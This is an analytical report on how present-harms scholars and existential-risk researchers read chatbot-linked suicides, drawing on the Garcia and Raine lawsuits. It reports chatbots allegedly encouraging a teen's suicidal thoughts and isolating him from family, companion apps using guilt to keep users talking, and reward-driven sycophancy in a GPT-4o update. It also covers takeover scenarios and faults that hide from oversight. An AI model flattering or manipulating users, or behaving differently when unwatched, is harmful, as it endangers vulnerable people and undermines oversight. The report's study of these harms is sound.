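# How present-harms scholars use companion-chatbot deaths in the debate over existential risk

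## The older dispute and the deaths that entered it

Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence disagree about which of its dangers the law should take up first. Present-harms scholars want research and law to start with the harm that AI systems already do to people, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest or emotional manipulation. Existential-risk researchers worry mainly about very capable systems that may come later, and especially about the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Since 2023 a new kind of evidence has entered this dispute. Several people, some of them teenagers, have died by suicide after long and intimate exchanges with chatbots, and a number of their families have sued the companies.

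Some of these deaths involve a companion chatbot, one built or used for a continuing social or emotional relationship. Others involve ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant but some users came to treat as a confidant.

The two camps want different kinds of law. In the chatbot cases, present-harms scholars look to product law, which covers the design of products offered to the public and liability for them, and applies to weak and strong models alike. Existential-risk researchers want frontier-model law, which would set rules for developers of the most capable models and is aimed at catastrophic risk. Their proposals vary in severity. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Stuart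 Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, described the demand more mildly as a "proposal to require adequate safety measures," as quoted in The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

A legislature could pass laws addressing both present harms and existential risk. The dispute is about which should take priority, and much of it concerns whether talk of existential risk draws attention and political effort away from present harms, known as the distraction claim.

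### A warning about software that mimics people

Two years before this dispute reached the general public, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models, programs that produce text from statistical patterns in earlier text, had grown too large. Much of the paper covers the energy and money that large models require and the prejudice they absorb from training data scraped off the internet. The part relevant to this report is about how readers interpret a model's text. When people talk, each builds a rough picture of what the other believes and intends, and uses it to work out what the words mean. People do the same with text from a language model because they cannot easily avoid it. But the paper argues that a model has no intention to communicate, so the reader supplies all the meaning and nobody is accountable for the words.

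As an example of what can follow, the paper describes how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's machine translation software turned his "good morning" into a threat. The translation was fluent, so nothing in it suggested an error.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" ends by warning that applications that aim to mimic humans believably "bring risk of extreme harms", and it calls work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". The paper only partly predicted the companion-chatbot deaths, though later readers can easily take this passage as a full prediction. The harms listed just before it are stereotyping, denigration, the growth of extremism and wrongful arrest, not emotional dependence or suicide. But the paper did describe how people treat fluent text as the words of someone accountable. That mechanism does not depend on the paper's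 more contested claim that language models have no model of the world, since a chatbot could represent the world quite well and still mislead a lonely user about what it is.

### Spring 2023

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the letter. The signatories asked whether humanity should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether unelected technology leaders should make that decision. They wanted developers to go ahead only once confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. They cited *Stochastic Parrots* in support.

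Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected within days in a reply published on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. In a passage that Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes, they endorsed several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, and pointed out that their own paper had proposed them. But they said these recommendations were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype".

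Their first complaint was the distraction claim, which Mitchell put most personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Second, the four argued that writing of "powerful digital minds" credits software with agency and so takes the blame off the people who build and sell it. They said it also encourages users to believe that there is a sentient being behind the text. In its summary of the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, DAIR traces the harm to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

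The first widely reported death linked to a companion chatbot became public the same week. On 28 March the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* published an interview with the widow of a man in his thirties who had died by suicide. He had come to despair over climate change and had spent about six weeks talking with "Eliza", a character on the app Chai. His widow told the paper that he would still be alive without those conversations. The family stayed anonymous. The account rests on her testimony and the chat records she showed to journalists, and no court has examined it.

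Three days later, on the day of the *Stochastic Parrots* reply, five academics responded to the Belgian case with an open letter, published by the university KU Leuven under the title "We are not ready for manipulative AI – urgent need for action". Nathalie Smuha, Mieke De Ketelaere, Mark Coeckelbergh, Pierre Dewitte and Yves Poullet argued that the danger lies in emotional manipulation by AI that imitates humans. Most users know they are talking to a machine, but the five argued that this knowledge does not protect them, because people bond with anything that seems to be a subject, often without noticing, and the bond leaves them open to influence. They therefore considered warning labels insufficient and called for quick public action while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. Their argument is close to the one *Stochastic Parrots* made about readers, but applied to a death.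 Someone could accept it regardless of their views on superintelligence.

Existential-risk researchers, meanwhile, were gaining influence with governments and the press. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), reporting for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Much of the critics' objection concerned Hassabis and Altman, who were warning that AI might end the human race while running companies that sold it.

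### Hanna and Bender's essay

That suspicion drives the best-known statement of the distraction claim, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (*Scientific American*, August 2023). They begin by listing harms that already occur: wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft by management software. They later add the theft of artists' work for training data and the traumatic labour of the contractors who label toxic material.

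Hanna and Bender argue that the executives' statements about extinction and the "toothless voluntary commitments" that companies made to President Biden that summer directed attention to hypothetical catastrophes and did not address existing harms. They say the companies' published research contributed to this, and they call much of it junk science because outsiders cannot reproduce it and trade secrecy protects it from scrutiny. For instance, nobody could check OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 solved problems absent from its training data, because OpenAI would not disclose the data. They conclude that policymakers should rely on peer-reviewed work about the harms of AI, including the harm of giving automated systems authority over people.

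The essay treats the danger of very powerful machines as fantasy partly on the ground that language models cannot reason, a premise that later progress in the models has made outdated. Its list of harms does not depend on that premise. On the central step of the argument, Hanna and Bender show that companies talked about extinction while doing little about discrimination, but not that regulators would have done more about discrimination if the companies had kept quiet about extinction.

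Hanna and Bender's essay set present harms against existential risk but did not mention chatbot deaths, although the Belgian case was already months old. Smuha and her colleagues had based their argument on a death and on manipulation, so the two lines of argument were still largely separate in 2023. Litigation in the United States later brought the deaths to the centre of the debate.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

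Character.AI is an app on which users talk with invented characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used the app for months before he died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court. Her lawyers, from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, describe the suit as the first of its kind in the country over a death.

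Garcia alleged that the defendants had designed the characters to pass for real people and that her son had become dependent on one of them in a relationship with romantic and sexual content. She also alleged that the app lacked adequate safeguards for a child who spoke of suicide. Character Technologies expressed its condolences, pointed to safety features it had since added, and asked the court to dismiss the case. Its main legal argument was that the First Amendment protects the characters' output as speech. Google said it had neither built nor run the app.

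On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead. She declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output is speech. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and kept Google in the case. The ruling was a setback for the industry, since software companies have often avoided product liability by arguing that they supply a service or publish expression. But in deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. Conway made no finding about why Sewell Setzer died, and other courts are free to disagree with her about the law.

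No jury will decide the matter, because in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, along with families who had brought similar suits in other states. They did not disclose the terms.

By then Character Technologies had closed open-ended chat to users under 18. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it named the winners of a court-supervised auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid for the app, the brand and the AI models at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney is to pay a further $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The main buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, intends to keep the app running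 without the accounts of minors. Dent's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (2026) calls the buyer a "mystery company". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that state regulators are resisting the sale, which still needs the court's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. Buyers in such sales usually take the assets free of the seller's old debts, so anyone with an unresolved claim over the app's past design would have to pursue what remains of the old company.

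### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. Strict liability matters most for the wider debate because it does not require a plaintiff to prove that the company was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains the Raines' argument that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. They also say that OpenAI already had technology to block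 requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI published a blog post on the day of the suit, promising better safeguards and easier access to emergency services. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, the company denied that ChatGPT caused the death and blamed misuse of the product, saying its terms required parental consent for minors and forbade users to bypass its protections. It added that Adam's difficulties had begun before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had pointed him towards help more than a hundred times. Both sides rely on the same chat logs, and no court has yet tested either side's reading of them.

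In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the case with eleven other suits against OpenAI and halted all twelve until a single judge could take charge. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. Some of the plaintiffs are living users who say that ChatGPT harmed them. The lawyers who asked for coordination blame design features such as a memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that suggest human empathy, and constant availability. Most of these are forms of anthropomorphic design, meaning features that make software seem like a person. The lawyers also blame sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

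The cases have moved slowly. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees them, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By early December there were no reports of a trial date or a ruling on whether ChatGPT was defective.

New plaintiffs have nevertheless continued to sue. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen complaints against the company over two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states accuse OpenAI of promising safety it did not deliver, citing suicide, delusions, sycophancy and the imitation of human feeling. They also raise "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, and Iowa has added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Existential-risk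 researchers have warned for years about loss of control over AI, and that concern now appears in consumer-protection suits alongside the harms from companion-style chat.

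## What present-harms scholars conclude from the deaths

Present-harms scholars use the chatbot deaths to argue that products already on sale do grave harm, and that the companies' design choices cause it. They therefore hold the companies responsible, rather than the users or an autonomous machine, and argue that ordinary product law can apply to those design choices. In their view, talk of existential risk takes attention that present harms need and flatters the companies by making their products sound formidable.

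Few writers make the whole argument in one place, but *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) comes closest. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji work at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil-liberties group, and they object to writing about chatbots as if they were people. Their examples include a headline in which ChatGPT "encouraged" a suicidal man to cut himself off from his family, and another in which AI models "Lie, Cheat and Plot Murder". They argue that such language shifts blame from the developer to the software, as the 2023 *Stochastic Parrots* statement did. They add that it makes a superintelligent machine sound plausible, which moves the discussion from current harms to hypothetical ones. They propose treating chatbots as products, and EPIC has drafted a model bill that does so.

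Williams and Tobin-Miyaji also say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, "is far from reality", citing disappointing business trials as evidence. Progress in the models has made that part of the essay out of date. Their point about responsibility still holds, because a company can be liable for a very capable product as easily as for a crude one.

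Other people make only parts of the argument. Torney (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the child-safety group Common Sense Media, called the danger of chatbots "not a theoretical problem", but the testimony concerned what children are using now, not existential-risk researchers. Hanna and Bender discussed existential risk directly in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, an interview from autumn 2025. Hanna called the probability of human extinction "the wrong question", and Bender described doomerism as "another kind of AI hype", reasoning that a company whose system might kill everyone must have a very powerful system. But neither mentioned the chatbot deaths. Hanna's examples of present harm were deepfake pornography, weapons targeting in Gaza and automated judgement of students' exams. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, has said that chatbots "are not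 your friends", but according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, she was making a case about surveillance by AI agents that can read people's messages.

### How design is supposed to produce attachment

The complaint about design predates the lawsuits. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People*, a September 2023 report from an American consumer-advocacy group, discussed Bender's work alongside the Belgian death. It explains that a language model can imitate any genre of writing in its training data, including back-and-forth conversation. The model fills in one side of a dialogue, and the user, who until recently had only conversed with people, imagines a mind behind it.

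Some of that illusion comes with the technology, but the report lists features that strengthen it, all of which companies can remove: the words "I" and "me", hesitations such as "um", voices, faces, expressions of emotion, opinions, and invented personal anecdotes. Sewell Setzer's death became public a year after the report was published. Rick Claypool, who wrote the report, called the death "a devastating example of the threat posed by deceptive anthropomorphism" in Public Citizen's *Addictive and Abusive Human-Like Chatbots Pose Deadly Threat to Users*.

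First-person speech is the simplest of these features. FlowingData (2025) quotes an example from Kashmir Hill's reporting for the *New York Times*, a ChatGPT refusal that began "My apologies, but I won't be able to help". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed replacing it with a notice that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests, so that the company replaces "I" as the subject. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with Shneiderman's criticism of human-like machines and said AI shows most promise on specific tasks.

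In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) use psychology to explain why a pronoun can matter to someone who knows it comes from a machine. They draw on a well-established line of research in which language, interactivity and a recognisable social role are enough to trigger social responses automatically. Attachment can form through text alone, as it does between people who fall in love by letter. This helps explain why Smuha and her colleagues had doubted that warning labels would protect users.

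Simulated empathy builds on the same response. In *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, Luria (2025), a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes chatbots that appear to pause in thought, exclaim "Ouch!" or say they are enjoying the conversation. She argues that the resulting attachment leads people to trust the content too much, and that a companion app could offer support without lines such as "I also feel that way sometimes." Warmth may also make the content worse. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a July 2025 Oxford Internet Institute paper that found that optimising language models for warmth made them less reliable.

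Memory turns separate chats into something like a relationship, because the software can refer to last week's quarrel or an old fear while keeping a consistent persona. Carlton (2025) contends in *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions* that OpenAI's system stored Adam Raine's most painful disclosures and drew on them to prolong later conversations. Carlton is policy director of the Center for Humane Technology and served as a technical expert in the Garcia and Raine cases, so this claim is close to the plaintiffs' own account, which no court has tested.

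The origins of sycophancy are less clear. Public Citizen's longer 2026 report, *Counterfeit Companionship*, cites an explanation from researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Developers train models on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so training rewards agreement. But researchers have also found sycophancy in models that had not been through this stage, so some of it may come from the original training text. For the argument about responsibility, it matters more that OpenAI admitted it had failed to test for sycophancy and then reduced it in later versions, because a court can ask why a company that was able to reduce the trait had not done so earlier. Public Citizen also cites researchers at Oxford and Google DeepMind who warn of a "single-person echo chamber", in which user and chatbot confirm each other's false beliefs while the friends who might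 have objected drop out of the user's life.

Follow-up questions prolong these conversations. In Carlton's example, ChatGPT could have answered a geometry homework question and stopped, but OpenAI had designed it to ask a further question. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a feature that prolongs them can also weaken the safeguards. The best figures on this kind of design come from a Harvard Business School study, summarised by Public Citizen, of 1,200 attempts to end a conversation on six companion apps. In 37.4% of cases, the reply tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance by implying neglect or by describing the character physically restraining the user. The study did not cover ChatGPT, and its evidence that companion apps try to prolong conversations falls far short of showing that doing so causes deaths.

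The evidence that the features together damage people is thinner. Public Citizen relies on a four-week study by OpenAI and MIT of nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. That fits the argument, but it is also what we would see if people who were becoming lonely for other reasons turned to the chatbot more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that conversations users chose to share publicly, which some other studies rely on, cannot show how common harmful exchanges are or whether they led to later self-harm. Fraser and colleagues call the deaths "sentinel events", meaning cases that reveal a plausible way for serious harm to happen but do not establish general causation. That seems about right, and it is a weaker claim than many of the advocates make.

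### OpenAI's statement and the "extraordinary new power"

A week after the Raines sued OpenAI, Muldowney and Bender (2025), in *Are We Supposed to Celebrate Lethal Technology?*, criticized the statement the company had published on the day of the suit. They objected first that OpenAI said expert input guided its work but named no expert. They also wrote that OpenAI "is fully responsible for this product", and objected that its phrase "as the world adapts to this new technology" treated ChatGPT as a natural event rather than "a set of design choices made by OpenAI itself".

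Muldowney and Bender found OpenAI's account of its safeguards contradictory, because it called conversations with ChatGPT "uniquely private" while explaining that classifiers and human reviewers examine some of them. They asked who labels the data for those classifiers, what psychological harm the work does to those workers, and how many languages the reviewers can read. OpenAI also said it had trained its models to shift into empathic language. The two replied that empathy happens between people and that a chatbot cannot have it. On that view, the safeguard looks like more of the simulated feeling that critics of the design already blame. Muldowney and Bender were also uneasy about a plan to connect users in crisis with licensed professionals, because it could leave OpenAI deciding who gets scarce care.

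Their best objection is to OpenAI's report that its newer model gave "non-ideal" responses in mental-health emergencies 25% less often than before. Without the starting rate, nobody can tell how many bad responses remain. Fraser and colleagues apply OpenAI's later estimate of 0.15% to some 800 million users and arrive at more than a million suicide-related conversations a week. That figure measures exposure, not harm, since many of those people would have been in distress anyway and some may have got help. But with so many conversations, even a small failure rate could affect many people.

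The same newsletter records an exchange about the Belgian death. The writer Stephen Marche had reviewed Hanna and Bender's book *The AI Con* in the *New York Times* and found it too dismissive of the technology. He wrote that no mechanical object had ever talked anyone into suicide before, and that this was evidence of "an extraordinary new power". Muldowney and Bender asked whether that was supposed to be a good thing, and Hanna answered that by this standard student loans are an incredible innovation.

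The sarcasm rejects the inference that a system must be capable because it can contribute to a death. Debt can also drive people to despair, and it has no intelligence. If readers supply the meaning of a model's text, as *Stochastic Parrots* argued, then the force of a message depends heavily on the reader's state and on how the product is presented. The history supports this. Joseph Weizenbaum was alarmed that brief use of ELIZA, the program he built in the 1960s with a few scripted tricks, could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The model in the Belgian case was GPT-J, a free open-source system much smaller than the one behind ChatGPT. Present-harms scholars also have a tactical reason to resist Marche's inference, because treating a death as proof of power in effect advertises the technology. Bender makes the same complaint about predictions of extinction.

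Marche was wrong about what the death proves, but he noticed a real difference between a chatbot and a loan. A chatbot can reply at three in the morning and remember what the user said yesterday. The case against anthropomorphic design also depends on this difference. Anyone who rejects the deaths as evidence that models are powerful cannot use them as evidence that models are weak either.

### Six limits and a dispute with Bengio

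Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, turn the analysis of design into rules. The three work in Sweden, Dignum as professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, and they wrote just after bereaved parents had testified to the US Senate. Responsibility, they say, lies "first and foremost with the makers and regulators". They want regulation to impose six limits:

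- End conversations after a set period.
- Erase past chats, so that no emotional continuity builds up.
- Remind users regularly that the chatbot is not a therapist, a person or a friend, and that it makes errors.
- Block or redirect risky topics such as self-harm.
- Cap the number of interactions per day.
- Avoid simulating empathy or care.

Most of these limits address a mechanism described above. Erasing chats removes the stored profile, and a time limit ends the conversation before the safeguards weaken. The limits would also inconvenience the many people who want ChatGPT to remember a long project. Dignum and colleagues call them partial solutions and expect some users to find workarounds or move to unregulated providers. For the longer term, they want oversight during development, modelled on the programme that studied the ethical, legal and social implications of genomics.

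Dignum and colleagues then criticise Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who is now one of the best-known existential-risk researchers, and his co-author Eric Elmoznino. Bengio and Elmoznino had written that people can avoid dangerous situations by choosing to build AI that seems and functions "more like useful tools and less like conscious agents". Dignum and colleagues reply that such appeals "too easily shift the burden onto users", who face marketing and interfaces meant to make them see AI as more than a tool.

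This reading of the quoted sentence is unfair, because the sentence is about what to build, and users do not build chatbots. Both sides want software that seems less like a person, but they disagree about whether to require it by law. Dignum and colleagues later ask for binding rules instead of "exhortations to make 'better choices'", whether addressed to users or to builders, while the quoted passage only makes a recommendation.

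Dignum and colleagues close by citing Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", closer to electricity or the internet than to a new species. New products ordinarily come under some regulation, Dignum and colleagues say, and chatbots should too. But this conclusion does not depend on seeing AI as a normal technology, since someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could still want a time limit on a companion app.

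### Jain and the race to general AI

Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project helped bring the first American lawsuit over a companion-chatbot death, connects the deaths to the pursuit of AGI more directly than most scholars do. Zuckerman's *Govern or Be Governed* paraphrases an October 2025 conference session in which Jain described people as collateral damage in a race to AGI, a term she rejects. In her account, the companies see psychosis, grooming and death as necessary harms in building something supposedly good for society.

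Jain argues that a grand enough goal can make almost any casualty look acceptable to the companies. This claim about motives is harder to prove than the distraction claim, which is about regulators' attention, because it depends on what executives think. Internal documents would be better evidence for it than a panel discussion. Megan Garcia, speaking beside her, offered a simpler motive, profit. Carlton combines the two, writing that emotional attachment brings engagement, engagement brings market dominance, and dominance wins the race.

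Jain would use product liability and consumer protection against the companies. She told the session that a chatbot's words are the company's own output, so they fall outside Section 230, the American statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Gordon-Tapiero develops the product-liability theory in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*. Courts recognise two relevant kinds of defect, bad design and failure to warn, and an app built to maximise engagement and encourage dependence could have a design defect. The theory has yet to win at trial. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes that negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably turn on causation and the facts of each case, which is also where the research is weakest.

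By July 2026 about 250 people, roughly 80% of them men, had contacted Jain's organisation about harm they attributed to chatbots, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'Social media on steroids'* (2026). Because these people were looking for a lawyer, the number is weak evidence of how common the harm is, but it is some evidence of complaints beyond the lawsuits.

### Disagreements among the critics

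Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a long-standing critic of language models, predicted in 2022 that someone would die after using a chatbot. When news of the Belgian case broke, he published a set of questions and answers about it. He called causality "murky" and said no one could fully establish it, since such events usually have several causes and the man was already vulnerable. But he thought the chatbot may have contributed, because its replies missed signs of danger that any competent professional would have caught. He expected more such cases, perhaps thousands, and asked readers to sign the open letter on manipulative AI.

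But Marcus expected chatbots to do more damage to society through misinformation, cybercrime and, in the medium term, lost jobs. None of these is a risk of extinction, so his view shows that a person can put present harms first without ranking companion chatbots highest among them. Marcus was writing about a single case, before the American lawsuits. Public Citizen's 2026 report attributes eleven suicides to companion or companion-like products.

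Fraser and colleagues agree that companies should change particular features, but they think this remedy misses the underlying problem, which is corporate power over intimacy. They argue that a company keeps the revenue from long, emotionally dependent use while users, families and public services bear the distress and isolation, much as a factory's neighbours bear its pollution. This can happen even if nobody at the company intends harm. They add that a firm that manages the emotional lives of millions of people can also influence those people, whatever rules it follows about reminders or blocked topics.

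They therefore propose a general duty of care, which is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm, and an additional obligation to act in users' best interests. They base the duty of care on a principle they find across many areas of law, that those who profit from other people's reliance owe those people something in return. Specific rules would remain, but complying with them would not by itself satisfy the duty.

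This puts Fraser and colleagues at odds with some of their allies. Muldowney and Bender found little to like in OpenAI's safety statement, but Fraser and colleagues regard the company's later measures as the most sophisticated attempt so far to deal with harmful attachment. These measures include switching to a less emotive model when the system detects severe distress. Fraser and colleagues object that nobody outside the company can inspect or enforce them. They are also warier of simply removing emotional features. When OpenAI and the companion app Replika cut back such features, users reported a sense of loss, which Fraser and colleagues count as a harm in its own right. A ban on simulated care, such as Dignum and colleagues want, could cause the same loss for people who are already attached.

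A company cannot know in advance what would satisfy an open-ended duty, whereas an instruction to erase past chats is at least clear. Fraser and colleagues expect companies to press for a precise list of requirements, and concede that this has happened before. Britain set out to create a broad duty of care for online platforms but ended up with fairly specific rules that protect any company that follows them.

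## How existential-risk researchers read the same deaths

Nate Soares wants a worldwide ban on progress towards superintelligence, which no duty of care or list of design limits would deliver. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone. In September 2025, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an interview that month, about two weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI, Soares used their son's death as evidence for the book's thesis.

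Soares said that when chatbots engage with teenagers in a way that drives them to suicide, "that is not a behaviour the creators intended." Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert* (2025) also quotes him calling one such case "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic if these AIs grow smarter". He argues that training produces behaviour slightly different from what developers ask for, and that they cannot fully close the gap. A small gap may harm some of a chatbot's users, but in a system more capable than people at every task, it could kill everyone. His book describes an AI that remakes the planet and wipes out humanity as a by-product. Soares expects companies to build such a system. He could not guarantee that it was even a year away, and would not be shocked if it took twelve. He therefore wants governments to agree on a ban, modelled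 on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

*AI-Induced Psychosis*, on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book, argues that models feed users' delusions while seeming to know better, and go on doing so while their developers try hard to stop it. It rejects the argument that small harms now foretell bigger ones later, and grants that chatbots have also done a lot of good. The Raine case may be an example of a model that seemed to know better. OpenAI says ChatGPT pointed Adam towards help, and his parents say it encouraged his suicidal thoughts. If both are right, the model sometimes gave a terrible answer even though it could give the right one.

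### Accident or design

Adam Raine's parents make almost the opposite claim about intention. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers describe ChatGPT as "functioning exactly as designed" and the death as "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case". They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule that made ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, because refusals interfered with engagement. Camille Carlton went further in a statement that the Tech Justice Law Project published with the suit, calling the death "the inevitable outcome of an industry focused on market dominance above all else".

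But the complaint rests only partly on the claim that the product worked as designed. The lawyers say the new instruction also barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm, a rule they consider incompatible with staying in the conversation no matter what. They also allege a "safety flaw" in which the safeguards weakened over long conversations. They infer from a later OpenAI document that the company had tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used, almost entirely on single questions. In one self-harm category, the model scored 100% on those questions but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it on longer dialogues.

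Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted a safeguard that failed a quarter of the time. This part of the complaint is close to Soares's picture of a company that did not get what it asked for, though the parents also allege that OpenAI knew and kept selling the product. Their strict-liability claims do not require proof that OpenAI wanted the result.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The two readings can be compared using an episode that OpenAI has described in some detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Adam had died about two weeks earlier, so this version played no part in his death and is relevant to his case only as an analogy.

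OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. In training, the company scores the model's answers using several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

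OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good and a small user trial went well, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Both sides can find support in this episode. A company that sells subscriptions has obvious commercial reasons to want users' approval, and OpenAI chose to train the model on it, then gave it more weight than its testers' concerns. Those decisions fit Muldowney and Bender's description of ChatGPT as a set of design choices. But OpenAI also discourages sycophancy in its written rules for the model, and it withdrew the update within days. The withdrawal is better evidence of what the company wanted than its later statement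 that the behaviour was "not intended".

The Raines' lawyers also use the episode, though not quite fairly. They quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" as if it described the model Adam had used. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, shows that the admission was only about the April update. OpenAI's fuller account would help the lawyers more, because the company says there that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

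The two readings are compatible as accounts of what went wrong, because a company can choose a training method for commercial reasons and still fail to get the behaviour it wants. They conflict over what would prevent a repeat. If OpenAI picked a bad training signal and skipped a test, liability gives it a reason to choose better signals and test more. But if any signal would have produced some unwanted behaviour, liability will lead the company to fix only the failures that people notice.

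The evidence on chatbots mostly supports the view that developers' choices matter. Tim Hua's experiment, *AI-induced psychosis: a shallow investigation*, tested how different models respond to users with delusions and found that their responses differed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Craziness Notes*, Hua rated DeepSeek-v3 by far the worst and GPT-5 a notable improvement on GPT-4o. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, which weakens the suggestion that they are trying hard and failing.

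Soares's inference to catastrophe also needs a system that its makers cannot withdraw. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in a day, and nothing in the Raine case suggests that ChatGPT could have stopped it. But OpenAI caught the newer version's flattery because it was obvious in ordinary use. A more capable system might have faults that appear only when nobody is checking, and those would be much harder to catch.

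### Campaigners who join the two concerns

Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, borrows from existential-risk researchers to argue against companion chatbots for children. In a letter in *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* (Issues in Science and Technology), he calls for red lines, or "categorical limits on design and deployment". He doubts that companies can meaningfully correct a system that generates unbounded content and is optimised to keep users engaged. He would start with the GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress that he says would prohibit emotionally immersive companions for minors.

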